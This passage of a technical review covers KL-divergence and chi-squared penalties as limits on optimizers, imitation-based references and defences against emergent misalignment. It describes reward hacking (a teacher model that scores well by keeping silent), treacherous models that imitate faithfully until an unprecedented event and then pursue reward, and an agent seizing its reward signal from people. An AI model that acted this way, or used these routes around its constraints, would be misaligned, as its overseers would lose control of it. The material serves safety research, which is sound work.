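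Suppose an agent makes twenty choices, and its default picks each of two options half the time. Always following one particular sequence only doubles the probability of each choice. But the default produces that sequence about once in a million times, so the agent makes it about a million times as likely, for a total KL divergence of 13.9 nats. The choices might be twenty small edits to a computer system, each harmless alone, that together disable its backups.

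Quantilizers have the same problem, and MIRI notes that they behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that samples from the better half of its options at each of twenty steps can also make a sequence about a million times as likely. If it ranked whole sequences and sampled from the better half of those, it could at most double the probability of any one sequence. Limiting each step separately is enough when the choices are independent and total harm is the sum of separate harms, but not when the harm comes from the combination of choices.

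Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of episode length with a language model playing a teacher. Its reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but once the model found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning anything. They therefore built a model that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, set at 10 or 20 nats.

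The model learned to score well by saying nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once the silence had begun, the default also predicted more of it. Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations while keeping the total budget the same, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats, but became more frequent with 20, since the initial change of behaviour now affected a longer conversation. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should pay attention to total divergence instead of divergence per token.

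Even the total divergence can fail to reflect how long a change lasts. Suppose a robot's default policy takes a certain turning on one trip in a thousand, then drives normally for 10,000 steps in an unfamiliar district. A policy that always takes the turning and otherwise follows the default has a total divergence of 6.9 nats, or 0.0007 per step, but it spends nearly all its time in that district, where the default spends a thousandth of its time.

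### Charging more for large increases

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalizing that difference directly. They compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy is in each state and takes each action there. This would penalize the robot for the time it spends in the unfamiliar district, even if it drives there exactly as the default would.

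They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which is the average under π of the ratio π/p, minus 1. It has no logarithm, so the penalty grows much faster than KL when a policy makes a rare outcome common. A quantilizer's average ratio is 1/q. If a policy can be any distribution with an average ratio of at most 22,026, the probability of the one-in-a-million harm is at most the square root of 22,026/1,000,000, or 14.8 per cent. The limit is 2.2 per cent for the quantilizer and 76 per cent under the KL budget.

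There is also a statistical reason for this choice. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that chi-squared divergence measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the default's responses carries over to a new policy. The average size of the reward model's errors can grow by at most a factor of the square root of the average ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the default's. Suppose a policy raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent. Its KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but its average ratio is about 101, so the reward model's errors could be ten times as large as they were on the default.

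Huang and colleagues penalize the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. With a reward range of 10β, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to 22,026 times as likely as under the reference policy. Under the combined penalty, a single rare response that scored 10β above all the others would become only about nine times as likely. The limit under the combined penalty grows roughly in proportion to the reward range divided by β, while the limit under KL alone grows exponentially with that ratio.

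The stronger penalty also limits how much more likely good answers become. In the earlier example with three responses, optimizing with the KL penalty at β = 1 raised the probability of the rare response C from 0.1 to 11.3 per cent. The combined penalty would let it rise to just 0.44 per cent, which is an improvement only if the reward model overrates C.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their proposal in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. In the traffic simulation, a few automated cars were meant to reduce everyone's travel time but were rewarded for average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter travel time when people drive normally, but not when a policy optimizes speed alone. In all the environments, penalizing changes in occupancy gave better results on the true objective than penalizing changes in actions. Chi-squared divergence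 often did better than KL divergence and was less sensitive to the penalty strength. Kwa and colleagues point out that their result on heavy-tailed rewards still applies if developers switch to occupancy but keep KL divergence.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak and derive a stronger one. They ask how bad the outcome could be if all that developers know about the true reward is its correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Let m be the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the policy does nothing that the reference policy never does, the true reward improves by at least

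r m − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. The formula rewards a higher proxy score, but it subtracts more as the chi-squared divergence, χ², increases.

Applying it to a quantilizer shows roughly how mild an optimizer has to be. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. For a single choice, a quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1.

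| Fraction q | Average proxy score | True improvement if errors average out at every score | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 1/4 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.31 |
| 1/10 | 1.75 | 1.40 | −0.06 |
| 1/100 | 2.67 | 2.13 | −3.62 |

Selecting more strictly for a high proxy score keeps improving the result if the proxy's errors are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable at every score. But if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, even choosing from the top tenth could make the result slightly worse than the default. That choice diverges from the default by only log(10), or 2.3 nats, well below the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their experiments with cheerful text.

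Liu and colleagues train policies to maximize the guaranteed improvement directly. In five simulated environments, these policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. To use the guarantee, developers need a value for r, which they can estimate only by checking the true reward on a sample of the default's behavior.

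## Can an optimizer exploit a default learned by imitation?

In theory, an optimizer can exploit a default learned by imitation, and a small experiment with a language model suggests the same. All the limits in the previous section hold relative to the reference policy. Developers would prefer limits relative to a trusted policy, such as the behavior of careful human demonstrators, but they usually have only a model trained to imitate one. Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an optimizer can exploit the differences between the imitation and the original, and that more training data does little to prevent this.

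### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Training an imitator p on demonstrations from a trusted policy τ makes KL(τ||p) small. The imitator scores badly if it gives a low probability to something the demonstrators do, but loses very little by giving a small positive probability to something they never do. When a new policy π is then trained, the KL penalty keeps KL(π||p) small. Safety depends on KL(π||τ), which neither of the other two divergences limits.

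KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the demonstrators, while the policy is far from the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues show this with their coin that never lands heads. If that coin represents the demonstrators and the imitator's coin lands heads 1 per cent of the time, KL(τ||p) is 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. If the trained policy copies the imitator, KL(π||p) is zero, but KL(π||τ) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the demonstrators never do. Even a policy whose coin always lands heads is only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

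More demonstrations help if the same situation keeps recurring. A common rule for estimating probabilities adds one imaginary heads and one imaginary tails to the observed counts. After a thousand tails in a row, this rule gives heads a probability of about one in a thousand, and a policy that always produces heads has a divergence of 6.9 nats from this estimate. After a million tails, the divergence is 13.8 nats, so a thousand times as much data only doubles it. In a situation with no precedent, extra data may hardly increase the divergence.

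### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could predict the next action. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. After every action, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that action.

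For every program, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has not yet happened, such as the first time an action would probably send an email to the White House. After the event, the second program predicts whichever actions a search finds will earn a high reward. It is k bits longer, because it must also describe the event, the reward and the search, so its starting weight is 2⁻ᵏ times the first program's. The demonstrations cannot change this ratio, because both programs made identical predictions about all of them.

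When the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2⁻ᵏ of the total weight. From then on, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log of the policy's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most k log 2, so the divergence is at most 0.69 nats per bit of description. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) If the description takes 20 bits, the policy can switch to near-maximal reward with a divergence of at most 13.9 nats, however long it runs afterwards.

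Neither the number of demonstrations nor their content appears directly in this bound, so it holds even if the demonstrators would never behave as the new policy does. Data can still raise the bound a little, because the search needs a target at which to stop. The target is the desired reward multiplied by the probability that the predictor assigned to the whole history so far. Any particular long history is extremely improbable, so the target is tiny, but a program can specify it roughly by its number of leading zeros. That takes about 50 bits for a history containing a trillion bits of information.

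The simplest event that has yet to happen also becomes more complex as experience accumulates. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by inviting readers to compare the simplest unprecedented event of their last month with that of their second month of life. But they prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. The proof treats reaching a given time step as an event. Reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is unprecedented when it happens, yet it is simple because 10¹⁰⁰ has a very short description. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, since new road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets.

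A policy can therefore imitate the demonstrators without using any of its KL budget until a suitable event occurs, and then use the whole budget. This works as long as the reward does not depend on acting early.

How much this matters depends on the limit on total divergence. A realistic description might take a few hundred bits. At 300 bits the bound is 208 nats, so a limit of 10 nats over the agent's whole lifetime might still prevent the switch, and Cohen and colleagues accept that a tight enough lifetime limit would help. A penalty per nat is easier to overcome. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 208 nats subtracts 20.8 units of reward once, and an agent that gains an extra 0.01 at every step makes up the loss in 2,080 steps.

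The theorem shows that some policy can get near-maximal reward with a fairly small KL penalty. To conclude that this policy is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous. Their example is an agent that can keep its reward at the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward signal away from people.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions. A policy allowed to move 10 per cent of its probability scores highest by moving that whole 10 per cent to the top-scoring action, even if the trusted policy never takes that action. They prove that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have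 zero probability under the reference. So does a finite chi-squared divergence, which could reach about a million for the 20-bit switch, but developers would still be measuring it from the imitator rather than from the trusted policy.

### A teacher that falls silent

The silent-teacher experiment from the previous section tests part of this argument. The reference policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model that also generated the student's lines. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, and an episode lasted 256 tokens. An empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Silence led to a high total score because many more replies fitted into an episode.

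As in the theorem, most of the agent's KL divergence from the default came from the switch. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to allow the change of spacing, and the agent kept the student silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts from the two kinds of agent and the original model.

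| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The larger budget made the teaching worse, although 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues relate this to the missing triangle inequality. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, had a teacher who repeatedly gave no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict.

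That is a guess about the training data, and the arithmetic holds only if the agent behaves this way in every conversation. If it behaves this way in only half of them, such conversations would have to make up less than about one in two billion of the data for their rarity alone to put the agent 10 nats away.

The experiment shows an optimizer turning an imitative model towards a simple behaviour with little KL divergence from it. It does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, since silence would be simple under any reward. Cohen and colleagues also did not vary the amount of training data or test a switch after an unprecedented event, so the most worrying parts of the theorem remain untested. They say that Mixtral and the training process were both too weak to produce the predicted failure exactly. A stronger imitator might predict more accurately that teachers keep talking,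 but it might also come closer to the Bayesian ideal and be slower to rule anything out.

An agent could exploit its reward without writing anything as odd as a silent lesson. A reply in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty keeps text natural mostly from sentence to sentence, so the model can still write long, fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to reward hacking. The reply gives no measurements to support this intuition.

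### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but changing the reference policy. The new reference, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), weights many models of the demonstrator by how well they have predicted so far, as the Bayesian imitator does. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it, instead of averaging their predictions. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

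Suppose three leading models disagree about an assistant's next action.

| Next action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the client | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Delete the client's account | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | | 0.60 |

If model 3 has 1 per cent of the weight, an ordinary Bayesian average gives deletion a probability of 0.006. An optimizer could then make deletion certain with a KL divergence of 5.1 nats. Under the pessimistic imitator, no finite KL budget allows it. If model 3 is wrong, the demonstrator's answer is also evidence against it. Similarly, a twin program that switches to reward-seeking after a new event would cause the imitator to query the demonstrator, because the twin would disagree with the original.

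The pessimistic imitator gives each action the minimum probability that any leading model assigns it. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator therefore never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering probabilities in the reference can only increase the divergence, so KL(π||imitator) is at least as large as KL(π||τ), where τ is the demonstrator's policy. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of τ, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

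A setting called α determines which models count as leading. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier models. The chance that the true model ever drops out of the leading group is at most α divided by its starting weight. Designers therefore have to set α well below that starting weight, which they can only estimate, and the true model must be among the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results.

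They illustrate the method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 possible models of the agent. At step 1,000 of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation ranged from 0.11 to 0.44 across the leading models. The best-fitting model gave 0.22, and the imitator used the lowest value, 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or in about 4 per cent of the cases where a client needed a restaurant.

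The proven limit on questions is far weaker than this result. It bounds the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking, and the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ in this example if all the models start with equal weight. The sum can also be finite while the questions continue forever, provided they become rarer. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop completely.

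An optimizer that uses this reference must also be able to ask the demonstrator to decide. In the three-model example, a policy that never asks has a divergence of at least 0.92 nats at that step, because the listed actions have a combined probability of only 0.40. If the leading models agree on no action, every action has infinite divergence and asking is the only option.

At best, a pessimistic imitator restores the limits that would apply if the trusted policy itself were the reference. A budget of 10 nats could still raise the probability of harm in the earlier example from one in a million to 76 per cent. Pessimistic imitation works best against actions that the demonstrators never take. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". This restriction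 matters most for tasks that people cannot do, where the best method may be one that no demonstrator would use.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for large models, because the exact method would have to track an enormous number of possible demonstrators. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a simpler, related method that uses a fixed set of models. It draws a candidate output from one of them at random. The chance of accepting the candidate is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all their probabilities. If three models give a text probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and s is 2, the chance is 60 per cent. If two of the models give it zero, the method always rejects it. After a set number of rejections, the method returns no answer.

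Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic instead of the reference policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With a pessimistic reward model, they did better without the penalty, despite moving far from the reference policy. This approach avoids relying on the imitator in unfamiliar situations, but it works only if the reward model is pessimistic enough there.

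### How many questions would it ask?

Michael Cohen presented the pessimistic imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), posted on the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. The discussion centred on treacherous models, which predict a demonstrator accurately until a chosen moment and then predict a harmful action. The twin programs in the later theorem behave similarly.

Paul Christiano replied with a case that would require a very large number of questions. There are a million models of the demonstrator, only one of them correct, and a million risky decisions. At every decision but one, a single wrong model makes a different prediction from the rest. At the remaining one, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action and only the correct model predicts something else. The imitator can never safely ignore a single differing prediction, so it has to ask every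 time. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the correct model's starting weight, which Christiano thought was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

Cohen agreed, and added that the limit he had proved was even worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because most wrong models would make some early mistake. If each observation halved the wrong models' weight, the number of questions would grow only logarithmically with the inverse of the correct model's weight. The remaining models would all be good predictors, so the important quantity was the weight of the treacherous ones relative to the correct one.

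Christiano was not reassured, writing that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for the correct one to need 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The treacherous model would then have 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, and asking a number of questions proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Cohen expected the treacherous model to need more bits, since it must work out what the demonstrator would do and also decide when to betray. Christiano answered that part of a program can need a longer description than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

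Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposed a less demanding rule in the replies to *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Suppose treacherous models have a total starting weight of at most ε, and the correct model has at least δ. The imitator can act if all the remaining models agree, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε, since treachery cannot account for a difference that large. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator. It asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, so if treacherous models have a thousand times the weight of the correct one, it needs about a thousand questions. Christiano accepted the calculation for demonstrators who never act at random, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

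Cohen does not think imitation is especially dangerous by itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause extinction, including one about deceptive models, and explain why they think these arguments fail. An imitator acting alone would rarely take actions to which it assigns a small probability, but an optimizer that uses the imitator as its reference searches for those actions.

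### Confidence where there is no data

Another objection is that no real system performs Solomonoff induction, which cannot be computed exactly. Cohen and colleagues respond that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone trying to make systems reason more carefully. But real networks can also fail by not being open-minded enough. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that reference policies for simulated robots were too confident in unfamiliar situations.

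Their reference policies were neural networks that learned from expert demonstrations. For each situation, such a network gives a bell curve over possible movements, with a mean μ₀ and a variance σ₀². The variance should grow in situations far from any demonstration, because the network has no evidence about what the expert would do there. Instead it fell to nearly zero. If the trained policy has mean μ and variance σ², its divergence from the reference is

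KL = log(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose the two means differ by 0.5 and the trained policy has a variance of 0.01. The divergence is 12.5 nats if the reference's variance, σ₀², is also 0.01, but 128 nats if σ₀² is 0.001. The penalty therefore pulls hardest towards the reference where the reference's predictions are unreliable. The gradients used to adjust the policy grow in proportion to 1/σ₀² and can make learning unstable.

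Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by giving the reference fixed mean movements that achieved 60 per cent of the best performance and changing only its variance. At very small variances, the penalty and gradients grew sharply and the robots learned slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

The effect was severe when a simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door. All the reference policies had the same mean movements, which alone succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the trained policies never succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time. A minimum variance of about 0.01 did not prevent this. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, success rose to nearly 100 per cent. With 15,000 data points, the Gaussian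 process increased the time per round of training on one task from 12 to 47 seconds.

Overconfidence also affects the proposed remedy for open-minded imitators. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, might stand in for the leading models, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible. Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles did not fully prevent the collapse in variance. If every network makes the same confident mistake in an unfamiliar situation, the lowest probability is still high, so the imitator does not ask for help.

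Even with better estimates of uncertainty, designers would still have to choose what a system should do where it has no demonstrations. The Gaussian process lowers the penalty in those situations, so the simulated hand can explore and learn from its failures. This is sensible when the worst result is failing to open a door. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with mistakes that people cannot undo, which an optimizer can cause by exploiting a low penalty in unfamiliar situations. Their pessimistic imitator instead responds to uncertainty by stopping to ask for help.

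## Does anchoring to a safe model keep a model safe?

A KL penalty towards a safe model can prevent most of the damage from harmful training data, but the protection may last only while the penalty is applied. The reference policy is less of a worry here than it was for Cohen and colleagues, because developers have already trained a model to behave well and want it to stay that way while they or their customers teach it something new.

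The problem became pressing in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. It worries companies that let customers fine-tune models on their own data.

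### Four harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already behaved safely. They fine-tuned it on 5,400 subtly bad answers in each of four fields. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes a loss that is high when the model assigns low probability to the training answers. They added to this loss a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same harmful examples. The weight λ plays the same role as β, except that it sets how much each nat of divergence adds to the training loss instead of how much it takes from the reward.

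Afterwards they asked the model eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They also asked questions from the training field to measure how much of the narrow bad behaviour the model had learned. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, with λ at 0.1.

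| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

Broad misalignment fell by at least 90 per cent on every dataset. The model also learned less of the narrow behaviour, which Kaczér and colleagues count as a drawback because a company would want a defence that does not interfere with its customers' tasks. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, did not remove this trade-off. On the medical data, a weight of 0.03 preserved the bad medical advice, at 52.5 per cent, but broad misalignment rose to 10.3 per cent. A weight of 0.3 eliminated broad misalignment but also nearly all the effect of the medical training.

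Most of these scores come from single runs. The same legal setting scored 2.2 per cent in one set of results and 3.0 per cent in another, so small differences between methods mean little, but a fall from 25 per cent to 2 per cent is far larger than this variation. The small number of questions is a greater weakness. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) argues that the original eight questions give limited statistical power, and replaces them with 240 prompts in eight categories.

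A defence based on data did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues took harmless question-and-answer pairs and selected those to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the safe model did. Adding 5 per cent of such data cut broad misalignment to 0.8 per cent on the legal dataset and 1.5 per cent on the medical one, and the model learned the narrow task as well as it had without a defence. But its answers were less coherent than under the KL penalty. On a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the KL penalty reduced broad misalignment more than the selected data did on three of the four datasets, but it again interfered more with learning the narrow task.

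### Redefined operators and Faroese questions

To test whether the defences also block harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems that change what the symbols mean. In the first altered tier, plus and times swap places, so 4 + 2 is 8. The original model got none of these right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 30 per cent, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty left it at zero. Two further tiers, with more symbols redefined, gave almost the same result. On problems with the usual meanings, the model scored 48 per cent with the penalty and 37 per cent without it.

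The original model gives 6 almost all the probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the penalty for any other answer is large, however harmless that answer is. But the formula doesn't fully explain a score of zero. Suppose the original model gives the right token a one-in-a-million chance, the training loss and the penalty both count one token at a time, and the penalty uses the KL direction usual in RLHF. At λ = 0.1, the model that minimises the combined loss would still produce that token about 68 per cent of the time. The complete failure may therefore be partly due to how the training run scaled the penalty or searched for a solution.

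The same penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering reading questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of the questions correctly. It reached 41.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6 per cent with the KL penalty. The answers are extracts from a passage in the prompt, so learning this task may require a smaller change in the model's probabilities than learning new rules of arithmetic. Kaczér and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds for some of the other defences, but they don't report doing so for the KL penalty. They also leave open how much the penalty would hinder customers' real tasks.

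### Taking the penalty away

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used the penalty to produce a model that misbehaves in only one field in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and 40 per cent of general ones. They then trained it again with a KL penalty measured only on questions from other fields, such as finance, which left its medical answers free to change. It now gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

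Adding good advice from other fields to the training data did not produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment still appeared when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. It disappeared at one part bad advice to twelve parts good, but then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

When the researchers then continued training the narrowly misaligned model on the same medical data without the KL penalty, it became broadly misaligned. Soligo and colleagues explain this by noting that the broadly misaligned model fits the medical data better than the narrow one, requires a smaller change to the original model's parameters, and loses less accuracy when random noise disturbs those parameters. One possible reason is that a narrowly misaligned model must also work out whether a question is medical,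 and its training loss rises sharply whenever it gets this wrong.

The penalty therefore preserved the model's general behaviour only while it was applied. It did not change which solution the medical data favoured, and the narrow solution was not stable enough to survive without it. A customer who continues training such a model without a penalty could unintentionally undo the protection.

A weak KL penalty can also leave a model with misalignment that a test misses. Some models trained with a smaller weight on the KL term gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the parameter changes from fine-tuning. These models had already learned the misalignment, but too weakly for it to show in their answers to those questions. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned under the same scaling.

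The reversion required more training on harmful data, so it doesn't suggest that a protected model will turn bad in ordinary use. The reverse also happened. When the researchers added the penalty to a broadly misaligned model, further training eventually made the misalignment narrow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to repeat such experiments on varied data. Its models at first seemed to recover from misalignment after only a few good examples, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between misalignment and good behaviour.

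### Choosing the examples to anchor on

These two experiments measured the divergence on different examples. A KL penalty measured on the harmful examples directly opposes what the model would learn from them. Measuring it on other examples avoids interfering with that learning, but developers then have to choose examples that represent everything they want to protect.

A small set of safe examples can help keep a model safe. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, harmless answers. A KL penalty on those examples balanced learning the medical task with staying safe elsewhere better than more elaborate methods did. Simply training on the examples worked poorly. Qwen3-8B had not written the answers, so training on them taught it to imitate text from another source, whereas the KL penalty penalized departures from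 its original probabilities.

In a second experiment, the same group trained a small model on dialogues about greatest common divisors in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model became better at mathematics but also more inclined to confirm wrong answers. Only examples that corrected wrong answers to divisor problems protected it on those problems; examples that corrected wrong claims about capital cities did not.

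In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) anchored the model on 100 harmful requests, where they most wanted its behaviour to stay the same. Their divergence puts the safe model first, as in the human-like driving objective, so it mainly penalizes the loss of refusals. Whenever a training update for the customer's task would have increased this safety penalty, they also removed the part of the update that did so.

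The customer data used in the tests was for sentiment classification, with 5 to 25 per cent harmful examples mixed in. After plain fine-tuning, an automatic safety classifier flagged an average of 49.4 per cent of the model's answers to harmful requests. Mixing safety examples into the data reduced this to 22.8 per cent, and combining the KL penalty with altered updates reduced it to 4.0 per cent. Accuracy on the customer's task fell by less than one percentage point.

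*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a more selective penalty. It identifies internal features that cause emergent misalignment and penalizes the model only when training pushes them further in the harmful direction than they were in the original model. Even with this penalty, misalignment can return if training goes on long enough.

### A penalty that fades

Anchoring to the original model can also block traits that nobody can see in the training data. In subliminal learning, a student model trained on a teacher model's output picks up the teacher's preferences even when the output never mentions them. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) told teacher models to love a particular animal and had them solve school mathematics problems. They removed every solution that named the animal and trained students on the rest.

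Their defence is a KL penalty that stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then fades to zero by the end. The students' average probability of naming the teacher's animal as their favourite rose by 3.3 percentage points without the penalty and by 0.9 points with it. The students' gains in mathematics were nearly the same, at 23.0 points without it and 22.2 with it.

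The timing of the penalty had a clearer effect in a second experiment, where the teacher always reasoned in French. The researchers measured how often the student replied in French to ordinary English questions, averaged over training.

| KL penalty | Replies in French | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, untrained | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
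| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

A constant penalty preserved the student's English but prevented most of the improvement in mathematics. A penalty during only the first pass preserved nearly as much English and allowed most of the improvement. This seems to conflict with the result of Soligo and colleagues, because the student then trained for two more passes without a penalty and its language hardly changed. Perhaps the student had already learned so much from the data that the remaining updates were too small to change its language. Yanagisawa and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. They also could not reliably pass on misalignment through subliminal learning, so nobody knows whether a fading penalty would protect a safety-relevant trait.

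Stopping training early would avoid the need for a reference policy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports cases in which a model was still aligned when training stopped at 75 to 87 per cent of its progress on the task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and found none that left the model better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. In the animal experiments, stopping when progress levelled off did not prevent the students from acquiring the preference.

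### What else the reference passes on

A KL penalty preserves the reference policy's faults along with its safety. Jaques and colleagues suspected this when one of their melody models produced runs of repeated notes, as the frozen reference network tended to do. Elcock, Shen and colleagues measured it in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) across 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, stereotyping and willingness to accept shutdown. They fine-tuned four small open models on mathematics and programming, and compared each with its original version on standard tests.

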